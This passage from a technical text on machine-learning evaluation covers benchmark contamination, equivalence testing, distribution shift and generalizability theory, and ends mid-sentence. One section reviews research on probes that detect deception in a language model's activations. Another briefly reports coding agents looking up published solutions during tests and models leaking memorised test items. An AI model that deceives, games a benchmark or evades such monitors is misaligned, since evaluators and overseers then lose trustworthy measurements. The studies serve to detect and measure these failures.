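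Part of TruthfulQA can't be rebuilt at all. Its creators had removed many questions that a version of GPT-3 answered correctly, and that version is no longer available. Haimes and colleagues therefore copied only the questions about common misconceptions that had not gone through this filter. Their new set had to pass four tests:

| Test | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | Three models whose training data predate TruthfulQA answer both sets | Gaps of 1.3 ± 2.8, 1.2 ± 7.4 and 3.3 ± 8.0 points |
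| Machine recognition | A small language model learns to tell old questions from new | 53.7% correct, chance is 50% |
| Human recognition | People pick the new question out of three | 31.3% correct, chance is 33.3% |
| Similarity of meaning | Software compares how closely the questions within each set resemble each other | No significant difference |

Of the 20 newer models then tested on both sets, some scored as much as 16 points higher on the public questions. GPT-4 scored 11.1 points higher on them, and Mistral 7B scored 8.5 points higher.

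The tests that Haimes and colleagues use can't exclude a difference in difficulty between the original questions and the new ones. It is therefore too strong to conclude, as they do, that any significant gap must come from some form of "evaluation gaming", their term for processes that raise scores without raising practical usefulness. A new set passes if no test finds a difference at the 5% level, but a small test can easily miss a real difference. For Babbage-002, the gap was 1.2 points with a margin of 7.4, which is compatible with the new questions being 6 points harder.

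GPT-NeoX-20B gives stronger evidence that the sets are alike, since its margin is only 2.8 points. But all three models are weak, and a model that mostly guesses gets similar scores on easy and hard questions, so their results may not show a difference in difficulty that would affect GPT-4's score. Haimes and colleagues tried to reduce this problem, for example by showing the models sample questions and letting them choose several answers. A difference in difficulty alone could still explain an inflation of 5 points, though it would be hard to explain 16 points that way.

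### Testing for equivalence

Researchers in many fields also treat a non-significant result as evidence that no meaningful difference exists, when the study may have been too small or too noisy to detect one. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) calls this one of the most widespread misinterpretations in the scientific literature.

No test can show that a difference is exactly zero, as *Making 'null effects' informative* points out, but an equivalence test can show that it is too small to matter. The test assumes that the difference is large enough to matter unless the data rule that out. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) recommends using two one-sided tests. The researcher first sets a margin m, based on the smallest difference that would matter. One test checks whether the data rule out a difference of +m or more, and the other checks whether they rule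 out −m or less. If the data rule out both at the 5% level, the researcher concludes that the two sets are equivalent within the margin. This happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −m and +m.

Suppose the detector had caught 31 of 40 harmful replies in the replication set instead of 24. Its catch rate would be 7.5 percentage points lower than on the original set, where it caught 34 of 40, and the difference would not be statistically significant by an ordinary test. But the 90% confidence interval would run from a 7-point rise to a 22-point fall, so the developers couldn't claim that the two scores agree within 5 points, or even within 20.

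For two sets of different items, the number of items needed in each is

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² · 2p(1 − p)/m²

where p is the expected score. This gives an 80% chance of passing if the true difference is zero. At a sensitivity of 85%, a margin of 5 points takes about 870 harmful replies in each set, and a margin of 10 points about 220. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, uses 0.842 in place of 1.282 and so arrives at smaller numbers. Because both tests have to succeed, however, those numbers give only a 60% chance of passing.

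By the same formula, two sets of about 1,200 problems can establish equivalence within 3.6 points for a model that solves 90%, so a finding of "little overfitting" on GSM1k can't be more precise than that. The human check on GSM1k is much weaker. If its two averages come from separate groups of 14 people, the 90% interval for the difference runs from people solving 9% fewer new problems than old ones to solving 23% more.

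A statistically significant difference can also be too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, set an equivalence margin of 10 points between the languages. Ordinary significance tests found a difference for four models, but the largest was 4.8 points, and all 12 models passed the equivalence test. That margin suits a comparison of languages but is too wide to detect a leak that inflates scores by 5 points. A replication study needs a margin well below the inflation it is meant to detect, and researchers should state the margin before they see the results. This is rare in other work too. Singh examined 16 claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original and found no margin stated in advance.

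An evaluator can correct for a new set's difficulty instead of passing or failing the set. The evaluator measures each model's score gap between the original and new sets, subtracts the unexposed model's gap from the suspect model's, and combines their uncertainties. If each gap has a margin of error of 8 points, the corrected estimate of inflation has a margin of about 11. The correction assumes that harder questions affect both models' scores equally, which is doubtful when one model is much stronger.

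### Replication with newer models

Mathematics contests supply a new replication set every year, because the organisers write new problems in the same format. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME and of HMMT, a less prominent contest run by university students. It adjusted for changes in difficulty using the scores of human participants at the same rank in each year. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on AIME 2024 than expected after this adjustment, and QwQ-Preview-32B scored about 40 points higher. The discrepancy was much smaller for HMMT, which is less likely to be in training data.

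These contests have only 30 problems each, so the difference between two years' scores can have a margin of error of as much as 18 points for a model that solves 85%. Testing more models doesn't help much, since they all face the same problems. The 40-point gap is convincing and the contrast with HMMT supports the explanation, but a 10-point gap in one model could easily be chance. New contests can also include problems that resemble ones already online, as Balunovic and colleagues found for eight problems from AIME 2025.

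By late 2026, some models had memorised far more of their tests. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. It gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other test questions and answers that were not in its input, including 80% of GSM8K and 96% of HumanEval, a programming benchmark. The study then rescored all four models on 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked item wrong.

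| Base model | Average score | Leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last when leaked items are marked wrong. On the rebuilt image benchmarks, models with similar original scores lost similar amounts and the ranking hardly changed, but leaks can affect one model far more than others. The ranking that puts ERNIE last is not reliable either, because marking a leaked item wrong also lowers the score of a model that could have solved it anyway. On GSM8K, ERNIE's score falls from 91.2% to 17.2%. About 20% of the items were not flagged as leaked, so it must have solved roughly 86% of those. Either the leaks raised its score by only about 5 points, or many of the unflagged items had also leaked and the strict matching rule missed them.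 A replication set like GSM1k could show which explanation is right.

Many recent studies alter old items instead of writing new ones. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that two coding agents, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, lost 13.3 and 15.8 points when researchers changed the requirements or starting code of 89 familiar tasks. Altering items takes less work than building a replication set, but the changes may make the tasks harder or less clear. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* repeated an earlier experiment that had added irrelevant details to arithmetic problems. Three models, including Claude Opus 4.6, again showed a large drop at first, but it shrank greatly once the problems with ambiguous additions were removed. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain found that coding agents with internet access can also look up published solutions during the test. New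 tasks therefore help only if the agents can't access the solutions.

Leaks now differ so much between models that a correction measured on one can't be applied to another. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises buyers to look for a comparison of how the model they intend to use performs on public tasks and on matched new ones.

Benchmark creators can avoid most of the difficulty by splitting their items at random before release and keeping one part hidden, because both parts then come from the same distribution. Recht and colleagues knew of no such hidden part for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. *NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark of Thai law with 1,670 questions, has separate validation and test parts, and each of 13 models has scores on the two parts that differ by at most 0.16 points. It treats a much higher validation score in a later model as proof that the model was trained on the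 validation questions. A random split would usually produce larger differences, so the creators probably balanced the parts using these 13 models. A new model could therefore show a somewhat larger gap without any leak.

### What a faithful copy can't reveal

A replication set has the same faults as the original because it is built by the same procedure. In the X-ray benchmark described earlier, new images chosen in the same way from the same hospitals would also show chest drains, so classifiers that had learned to detect the drains would score just as well.

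A second test set built by the same procedure also can't reveal whether a model was overtrained on one type of task. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) distinguishes this from leaked test items. If a developer trained a model on a million invented problems in the style of GSM8k, the model's score would rise on both GSM8k and GSM1k, so the comparison would show no drop. It also wouldn't show whether the model could handle a differently worded problem or one with a missing number.

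If the detector does as well on new replies from the first chatbot as on the old ones, tuning, leaks or luck probably contributed little to its original score. But following the original procedure more closely doesn't help the operator of the second chatbot. If the first chatbot never hides dangerous instructions in fiction, neither test set will include any replies that do, and the operator still has to test the detector on them.

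## Testing on deliberately different data

The operator of the second chatbot already suspects that its replies differ from the original 200. A test set can include those differences on purpose, so the operator can measure how much each one matters.

### Designing the test

The operator first writes down the target setting: the chatbot, its users, their languages and the labelling policy. They then list the ways this setting may differ from the original one, and find or build a test for each.

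| Possible difference | Test | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| The second chatbot has another style | Its answers to the prompts behind the original replies | Prompts and policy |
| Dangerous instructions appear inside fiction | Harmful and harmless stories from the first chatbot | Chatbot and policy |
| The labelling policy is stricter | The original replies with new labels | Replies |
| Harmful replies are rarer | No new items, only the formula for the share of correct flags | Sensitivity and specificity |

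It helps to change one thing at a time, because if a test set has a new chatbot, a new language and new annotators, nobody can tell which of them lowered the score. Each new set also needs examples of both classes, such as harmful and harmless text. A detector that flagged every piece of fiction would catch all the harmful stories, and its mistakes would show up only on the harmless ones.

Before scoring anything, the operator fixes the version of the detector, the threshold and the comparisons of interest. The detector and its rival then classify the same items. Here are some invented results for fiction:

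| | Harmful replies caught, original set | False alarms, original set | Harmful stories caught | False alarms on harmless stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 34 of 40 | 8 of 160 | 48 of 100 | 12 of 100 |
| Rival | 32 of 40 | 14 of 160 | 61 of 100 | 14 of 100 |

The detector's sensitivity falls from 85% to 48%, and the ranking reverses. If the rival alone caught 22 of the harmful stories and the detector alone caught 9, McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.03. Taken at face value, these figures mean the detector catches more harm overall as long as fiction makes up less than about 28% of the second chatbot's harmful replies. But the detector's original lead in sensitivity is only two replies out of 40, so the rival may catch more whatever the share of fiction.

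### Leave-one-dataset-out testing

Many teams already have labelled data from several sources, so they can test on different data without collecting more. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, they train a model on all the datasets except one, choose its settings and threshold on those same datasets, and score it once on the dataset they left out. They repeat this for each dataset, training a new model each time. The separate scores are worth reporting because a good average can hide one very bad result.

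The usual alternative is to pool the datasets and hold out a random part. A model can then score well by recognising which dataset an item came from. Suppose two datasets of equal size contain 90% and 10% harmful replies. A classifier that can only tell the datasets apart will classify 90% of the held-out replies correctly by giving each one the more common label in its dataset, but this method won't help it on a third dataset.

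*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) used the leave-one-out method on classifiers of malicious prompts. For classifiers based on Llama-3.1-8B, it found a gap of 8.4 percentage points between ordinary and leave-one-out results. It then tried seven standard remedies, six of them on this model, which changed the leave-one-out result by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. The worst remedy removes part of the model's internal representation to separate the dataset's identity from the safety signal. The study concludes that the two overlap, so removing one damages the other. The study did not tune the remedies exhaustively, so a better version of one might still work.

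A left-out dataset is new to a model only if the model has not already trained on that kind of data. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) notes that the standard definition of such tests does not address pretraining, the earlier and much larger stage of training. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, raise the same concern about models trained on web-scale data. Researchers once counted sketches or paintings as new in image tests because ImageNet consists mostly of photographs, but a model trained on much of the web has probably trained on many of both.

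### Why tuning on the new data spoils the test

Domain generalisation is the field that trains models to work on data from unfamiliar sources. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared nine algorithms on seven collections of datasets under the same conditions. When they implemented ordinary training carefully, it did as well as the best specialised methods, even though it only minimises the average error on the training data. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) summarises the result as showing that most of the earlier gains came from inconsistent evaluation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. If that rule uses scores on the supposedly unseen data, the test no longer measures how well the method works on unseen data.

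Tuning can do more damage here than on a replication set, because models that look alike on the original data may differ greatly on new data. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained models to recognise tumours in tissue images from several hospitals. (This is John Miller, not the Miller who wrote *Adding Error Bars to Evals*.) Among models with 95% accuracy on images from the original hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. A developer who chose among them by their scores at the new hospital could report 95%, but without those scores might have deployed a model with about 50% accuracy there.

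An operator who can label data from the target setting may still want to tune the detector on it, and can do so by tuning on some of the labelled items and testing on the rest. The test score then describes a detector adapted to that chatbot, so it is a poor guide to how the detector would do on a third chatbot.

### Question answering on new sources

In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) built four new test sets for SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. They gave annotators nearly the same instructions, interface and pay as for the original. One test set used new Wikipedia articles, and the others used New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. Each had about 10,000 questions. More than 100 models from the SQuAD leaderboard answered the questions with their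 settings unchanged.

The researchers also answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves, after practising on 500 others. Scores are in F1, which for this task measures the word overlap between an answer and the annotators' answers. The slope is the points gained on the new source for each extra point on SQuAD, and R² is the share of the variation in new scores that a straight line explains.

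| New source | Average drop, models | Average drop, people | Slope | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 3.8 | 0.1 | 1.02 | 0.97 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 | 1.19 | 0.90 |
| Amazon | 17.4 | 3.0 | 1.36 | 0.89 |

Scores on the new Wikipedia questions differed from the original scores by only 1.5 points on average, so the annotation procedure is unlikely to have caused the larger drops. The human scores help rule out another explanation, that the Reddit and Amazon questions were unclear. Comparing SQuAD with an existing benchmark would have left both explanations open. For example, human F1 differs by 10 points between SQuAD and NewsQA because the two differ in much more than their source texts.

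The human baseline comes from a few graduate students and postdocs who knew the task well, so it indicates what is possible rather than what a typical reader would score. The models all date from 2020 or earlier, so their drops in score don't indicate how much a current model would lose. The method is still worth copying for any benchmark whose creators have documented their procedure.

### Accuracy on the line

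The slopes in the SQuAD study suggest that a model's score on new data is predictable even when it is much lower. Miller, Taori and colleagues examined this on a larger scale. They trained a varied set of models on one source, tested each on held-out items from that source and on items from another, and plotted the two accuracies against each other. In all, they trained more than 3,000 models. On the probit scale introduced earlier, the points often lay close to a straight line:

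Φ⁻¹(A_new) = a · Φ⁻¹(A_old) + b

Here Φ⁻¹ is the probit conversion, and a and b are the slope and intercept of the fitted line.

| Original data | New data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A replication set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | A replication set | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002 to 2013 | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras | New locations, models pretrained on ImageNet | 66 | 0.881 |
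| Wildlife cameras | New locations, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

Training a model for longer, giving it more data from the same source or changing its settings generally moved it along the line but not off it. Miller concludes in his thesis on this work, *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2022), that models' scores are unreliable when the data shifts but their relative ranking is often preserved.

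A simple model explains how such a line can arise. Let the items of two equally common classes be scattered around the points μ and −μ, with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ, scaled to length 1, has an accuracy of θ·μ/σ on the probit scale. Now suppose that in the new data the first point moves to αμ + βΔ and the second to its opposite, where Δ is a random direction, and that the spread becomes γσ. The new accuracy on the probit scale is

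(α/γ) · (θ·μ/σ) + (β/γσ) · (θ·Δ)

The first term is the old accuracy multiplied by a slope that is the same for every classifier. The second term is close to zero when the data have many dimensions, because a random direction is then nearly perpendicular to θ. All classifiers therefore lie near one line.

The derivation also suggests when models should stop following the line. If chest drains disappear from the X-rays at a new hospital, the data shift in a direction that some classifiers rely on, and θ·Δ is no longer small. The more a classifier depended on drains, the more accuracy it loses. Pretraining on other data can also break the pattern, since those data may contain information about the shift. Miller, Taori and colleagues found that ImageNet models that classified CIFAR-10 pictures without any training on CIFAR-10 followed a different line.

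### What a line allows an evaluator to conclude

If a line fits well, an evaluator can use it to predict a new model's score on the new data. The two CIFAR-10 models in the previous section both dropped by 0.45 on the probit scale when researchers rebuilt the test set. The line through those two points predicts that a third model with 92% accuracy on the old set should score about 83% on the new one. If the line rises, it is also reasonable to choose the model with the best original score, at least when the candidates' scores are far apart.

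Fitting the line requires labelled items from the new source and several models to test on them, though the same labels can be reused for later models. (A later section covers prediction without new labels.) The prediction also assumes that the new model resembles those used to fit the line. Most current detectors build on large pretrained models, so a line fitted to older models trained from scratch may not predict their performance well.

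Even with a high R², a fitted line can be too imprecise to compare models with similar scores. An R² of 0.995 still leaves scatter of about 7% of the spread between models, and 0.881 leaves about 34%. The CIFAR-10 models ranged from logistic regression to modern networks, so their scores were spread very widely, and even a small percentage of that spread could easily make two models a fraction of a point apart swap places in the ranking.

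Some shifts produce no useful line. The tumour models are one example, and CIFAR-10 pictures with equal random noise in every direction are another. R² was only 0.44 for those pictures, but it rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same pattern of variation as the pictures. Even if a line existed elsewhere, an operator can't assume that one exists for the second chatbot.

### Do these test sets reveal shortcuts?

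A shortcut, or spurious cue, is a feature, like the chest drain, that helps a model on the original data but not on some other data. If models relied on shortcuts, we would expect those with the highest original scores to do poorly on new data, but models that score higher on the original data usually score higher on the new data too. Some researchers concluded that harmful shortcuts are rare in practice.

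Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, draw a different conclusion. They derive conditions under which a shift reveals that a model relies on a shortcut, and show that the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading test sets they audited still show a line. In their view, these sets never make the shortcut fail, so they can't test whether a model depends on it. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates the problem using a classifier that recognises cows by the grass around them. New pictures of cows on other pastures would not expose the mistake. The study recommends looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that break an old association.

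This is a strong objection to using such test sets as evidence that a training method removes shortcuts, but a weaker one to using them to choose a model. If a hospital's patients resemble those in the test images and the line holds there, the model with the better original score is still the better choice for that hospital, whatever cues it uses. Random noise can destroy the line even when no shortcut is involved, so its absence doesn't prove that a test is good. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) proposes more direct criteria. Ordinary training should do worse on some groups than on others, the test should give different methods different worst-group scores, and its results should agree with those of other tests that meet the first two criteria.

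A strong overall correlation between original and new accuracy can also hide groups of images for which the relation is reversed. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models on four collections of chest X-rays and tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth. Across models, the correlation between original and new accuracy was 0.86. They then searched for images on which the models with better original scores did worse, and found a subset of 55,000, or 77% of the new data, where the correlation was −0.60. They computed that correlation on models not used in the search, so chance errors by particular models don't explain it.

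Subsets with a correlation of −0.3 or lower contained about half of the comments in a toxicity dataset, but only 6% of the images in PACS, where the new data were sketches. Random subsets kept the positive correlation. Wrong labels could produce a negative correlation, because better models disagree with them more often. That effect should be strongest among the images that most models got wrong, but the correlation there was close to zero.

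Even a correlation of −0.60 doesn't show how much accuracy the better models lost, and the loss could be small. Most evaluators also can't use the method, since it needs labels for all the new items and hundreds or thousands of trained models. The first version of the paper called the rising line "often an artifact" of pooling unlike items. The published abstract says only that it "can be" one, which fits the evidence better.

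Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues argue that a cue which works on average still harms people in the affected group, though they acknowledge the view that such a cue isn't spurious. Their argument seems right for a hospital, because a patient with an unusual condition gains nothing from a good average. It is less clear whether their result applies to current models. When they tested vision-language models without further training, the correlations on the selected subsets were all positive, between 0.62 and 1.00. They caution that this doesn't prove the models are robust, because the original and new images may both have been unfamiliar to the models, or both may have been in their training data.

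Bad labels in the training data may also matter. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to make accuracy on the original data and accuracy on the new data negatively correlated. A negative correlation is therefore a reason to check the training labels as well as to look for shortcuts.

### Whether success on one new set predicts success on another

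In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that does well on one unfamiliar dataset also does well on others. They studied natural language inference, the task of deciding how one sentence relates logically to another, using eight datasets and two families of language models, OPT (2.7 to 30 billion parameters) and OLMo2 (7 to 32 billion). They trained each model on a small number of examples from either SNLI or MNLI, two of the standard datasets, and tested it on the other seven.

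The models often did well on several new datasets, but every model did poorly on at least one. OPT 30B, trained on SNLI, scored 96.1% on SNLI and 86.0% on MNLI. On PAWS, which pairs sentences with very similar wording but often different meanings, it scored 49.7%, no better than chance, so a developer who tested only on MNLI would have missed the problem.

Scores on two new datasets can rise together simply because the model is getting better at the task. Boglioni and colleagues removed this effect with a partial correlation:

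1. They saved the model at several points in its training and measured its accuracy on the original dataset and on each new one.
2. For each new dataset, they fitted a curve that predicts the new accuracy from the original accuracy.
3. They subtracted the prediction from the actual score. A residual of +3 means that the model did 3 points better on that dataset than its original accuracy would suggest.
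4. They calculated the correlation between the residuals for each pair of new datasets.

These correlations could be strongly positive for one model and negative for another, even for the same pair of datasets. Doing unexpectedly well on one new dataset therefore did not consistently go with doing unexpectedly well on others. Larger models showed no clearer pattern.

This is compatible with accuracy on the line, which concerns the part of the new score that the original score predicts. Boglioni and colleagues removed that part and studied the residuals, and they followed each model through training instead of comparing many finished models. Some of the inconsistency is probably noise. Every OPT model scored within 4 points of chance on WNLI, ANLI and PAWS, and residuals from scores that close to chance can't be expected to show stable relations. Noise is a weaker explanation for the largest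 OLMo2 model, which scored between 65% and 74% on the same three datasets.

The study covers only one task, its models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and its checks for whether the models had already seen the test data were mostly inconclusive. It still gives a good reason to test on more than one new dataset. The next section discusses how many datasets a general claim needs.

### Probes for deception

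AI safety researchers face the same problem when they test probes. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of a language model's behaviour from its activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied probes meant to detect deception. They used AUC, the AUROC described earlier, to measure how well the probes ranked deceptive replies above honest ones. An AUC of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance.

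To train each probe, the researchers gave Gemma 2 9B a simple factual statement as its reply, once after an instruction to pretend to be honest and once after an instruction to pretend to be deceptive. The probe learned to distinguish the two instructions from the model's activations. The researchers left out the last five tokens (words or word fragments) of each statement to keep the probe from relying on whether the statement was true. They then tested the probes on ten datasets of the model's own replies in much richer situations, such as concealing abilities or lying under pressure.

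| Probe | Average AUC | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard instructions | 0.689 | |
| Best single probe for all datasets | 0.721 | 0.032 |
| Best probe for each dataset, chosen in hindsight | 0.797 | 0.108 |

For the last row, they wrote pairs of instructions for 16 types of deception, including bluffing, evasion and concealment, and picked the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results. The gain was largest on MASK's known facts, where the standard probe had an AUC of 0.374 and the best probe, trained on lying under pressure, reached 0.697. The standard probe therefore tended to score honest replies higher than deceptive ones. In one example, the model had instructions to protect Boeing's reputation but answered truthfully about software faults. The standard probe flagged the answer, but a probe for outright lies did not flag it.

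The results look very different when probes are trained and tested on the same dataset. Probes trained on 80% of a dataset's replies and tested on the remaining 20% had an AUC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. A developer who reported only those results would seem to have solved the problem. Some of these probes may have learned how a particular dataset was built rather than how to recognize deception, and testing them on datasets left out of training would help to check this. Smith and colleagues' doubts about deception labels also apply here, since several of the test sets come from MASK.

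Choosing the best of many probes after seeing the results inflates the gain of 0.108. To check how much of the choice was luck, Natarajan and colleagues split each dataset in half, picked the best probe on one half and ranked all 16 on the other. The chosen probe ranked first 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. The matching is therefore not all luck, but these ranks don't show how much of the gain would remain if the probe were chosen before seeing the results.

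In a second check, they generated test data for each of the 16 types and tested the probe designed for that type. It ranked in the top three for 8 types, compared with 3 expected by chance, and beat the standard probe for 12. They take this as confirmation that an evaluator who knows the type in advance can reach the higher performance. That conclusion is too strong, because the intended probe missed the top three half the time and the test data, much like the training data, came from asking the model to deceive in specified ways. The AUC comparison also covers only one fairly small model in English conversations, so it may not hold for agents that carry out long tasks.

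Natarajan and colleagues advise organisations to decide which kinds of deception worry them and to validate probes on matching scenarios. That is sound advice for an organisation with a specific concern. An organisation that doesn't know which kind to expect could run all 16 probes at once. But if each probe wrongly flagged 1% of honest replies, together they could wrongly flag anywhere from 1% to 16%, depending on how much their false alarms overlapped. The organisation would have to measure the combined rate on honest replies from its own setting before relying on it.

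## How many datasets, tasks and models a general claim needs

Suppose the detector's developers test it on five chatbots, using 40 harmful replies from each. It catches 34, 21, 31, 28 and 36 of them, or 150 of 200 in total. This 75% catch rate is a fairly precise estimate for these five chatbots, with a 95% Wilson interval from 69% to 80%. But the developers want to claim that the detector catches about 75% of harmful replies from chatbots in general, and the sample size for that claim is five, the number of chatbots tested.

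The same problem arises when a benchmark combines several tasks or datasets and people use its score to support a claim about tasks in general. The main sample size for such a claim is the number of tasks, however many items each task contains. Readers have to check what a benchmark means by "task", though, because some use the word for a single item. *L2-Bench* (2026), which tests models on language teaching, calls each of its 1,000 items a task.

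### Variance between tasks

Suppose an evaluator draws k tasks at random and tests a model on n items from each. The chosen tasks may be easier than most, and the chosen items may be easier than others in the same task. Let B be the variance of the model's true score between tasks, and W the average variance of item scores within a task. The variance of the measured average is then

B/k + W/(kn)

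More items shrink only the right-hand term. The left-hand term shrinks only with more tasks.

If a model solves 70% of items overall and each item is scored 0 or 100, the item scores have a total variance of 100² × 0.7 × 0.3 = 2,100. If the standard deviation between tasks is 10 points, the variance between tasks (B) is 100 and the variance within tasks (W) is 2,000. The table shows the results for 1,000 items.

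| Design | B/k | W/(kn) | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tasks, 200 items each | 20 | 2 | 4.7 |
| 50 tasks, 20 items each | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Calculation that ignores tasks | none | 2 | 1.4 |

An evaluator who has 1,000 items from five tasks and ignores how they are grouped will report less than a third of the real standard error. Even unlimited items from the same five tasks would only reduce the real standard error to 4.5, although differences between tasks make up just 5% of the variance in item scores. Questions that share a passage have the same effect, but a task usually has far more items than a passage has questions, so a small correlation increases the standard error more. The 1,000 items here provide about as much information as 95 independent ones.

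Fifty tasks usually cost more to build than five. If setting up a new task costs as much as adding r items, the best number of items per task is √(r × W/B). With the figures above and r = 20, that is 20 items.

The evaluator also has to estimate the spread between tasks, and five tasks give a poor estimate, so the usual 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors either side of the average instead of 1.96. The detector's five measured sensitivities have a standard deviation of 14.7 points, so the standard error of their average is 6.6 points and the interval runs from 57% to 93%. Some of the spread comes from testing only 40 replies per chatbot. Subtracting that part leaves a standard deviation of about 13 points between the chatbots themselves.

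### Forecasting one new task

A buyer often cares about a single new task rather than the average over all tasks. The forecast can miss because the estimated average is wrong and because the new task differs from the average, so its error has a variance of

B + B/k + W/(kn)

In the example, the typical error is 11.0 points with five tasks and 10.2 with fifty. It can't fall below 10, the standard deviation between tasks, because testing more tasks doesn't reduce how much tasks differ from one another.

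For a sixth chatbot, also tested on 40 harmful replies, the five earlier results give a 95% forecast range for sensitivity of about 30% to 100%. The operator can narrow this range only by labelling some of that chatbot's replies or by measuring a feature that explains why sensitivity varies, such as the share of fiction.

### Generalizability theory

Tasks are rarely the only part of an evaluation that could have been different. Generalizability theory, which comes from educational testing, accounts for several sources of variation together. Each source, such as the benchmarks, prompts or raters, is a facet. The object of measurement is what the scores are meant to distinguish, in this case the models.

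A facet is random if its levels stand for a larger set, and fixed if the claim covers only the levels in the study. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) treats writing tasks and raters as random because its conclusions are meant to apply to other tasks and raters, but treats its two types of writing task as fixed. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) resampled leaderboards for SWE-bench, a set of programming problems taken from software projects, in two ways: drawing problems from the whole pool, and drawing them separately within each project. The two methods gave score adjustments within 0.27 points of each other. This is reassuring for the existing mix of projects, but it doesn't support a claim about new projects, because neither method treats projects as random.

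A generalizability study, or G-study, splits the variance of the scores into components. There is one for the models, one for each facet, and one for each interaction. A model × benchmark interaction means that some models do relatively better on one benchmark and worse on another. A decision study, or D-study, then uses the components to predict how reliable other designs would be. For models p compared on n_b benchmarks under n_s test conditions, the generalizability coefficient is

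G = σ²_p / (σ²_p + σ²_pb/n_b + σ²_ps/n_s + σ²_pbs/(n_b · n_s))

A G close to 1 means that differences between the models' averages would mostly hold on other benchmarks and under other conditions. Benchmark difficulty isn't in the formula because it affects every model in the comparison, but a claim about absolute scores has to account for it.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) applied this to 60,112 scored answers. It tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and through three scaffolds, which are programs that wrap a model and may, for example, split a question into parts. The same scaffold sometimes moved models' scores in opposite directions. On a benchmark of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), one scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

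The G-study left out one model that had no sycophancy results. For the other five, the generalizability coefficient (G) was 0.25, and the interaction between model and benchmark made up 58.8% of the random variance. The D-study predicted that 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds would raise G to 0.51. If nearly all the error comes from the model × benchmark interaction, reaching 0.8, a common standard, would take roughly 50 benchmarks.

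These projections are very uncertain, since the 95% interval for G runs from 0 to 0.88. Without the sycophancy benchmark, the estimate rises to 0.58. Gringras concludes that developers shouldn't rely on a single combined safety score to decide whether to deploy a model. That seems right, though five models are also too few to establish that such a score is unreliable. The four benchmarks measure bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and needless refusal, and it is hard to say what larger set they represent. If a developer cares about only those four properties, the benchmarks are a fixed facet and the interaction is part of what the developer wants to know.

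### Choosing a design

A D-study helps most when one facet is easy to extend but contributes little error. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) illustrates this with simulated ratings of language learners' written requests. Here the requests are the object of measurement and the AI models are raters. Repeated runs with the same prompt and model had a median reliability of 0.93, but a single rating had a G of only 0.74 once other prompts and models counted as equally acceptable.

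| Prompts × models × runs | Ratings per request | G |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 1 × 1 × 5 | 5 | 0.78 |
| 4 × 1 × 1 | 4 | 0.84 |
| 2 × 2 × 1 | 4 | 0.88 |
| 4 × 3 × 1 | 12 | 0.93 |

Four ratings spread over two prompts and two models give a more reliable result than five repeats of one combination. If the claim covers only the three rating models in the study, G for the last design rises from 0.93 to 0.98.

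A facet with a single level can put a ceiling on G that no number of items will raise. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured this for benchmarks on which a judge, an AI model used in place of a person, scores the answers. With one judge and unlimited items, G can't exceed

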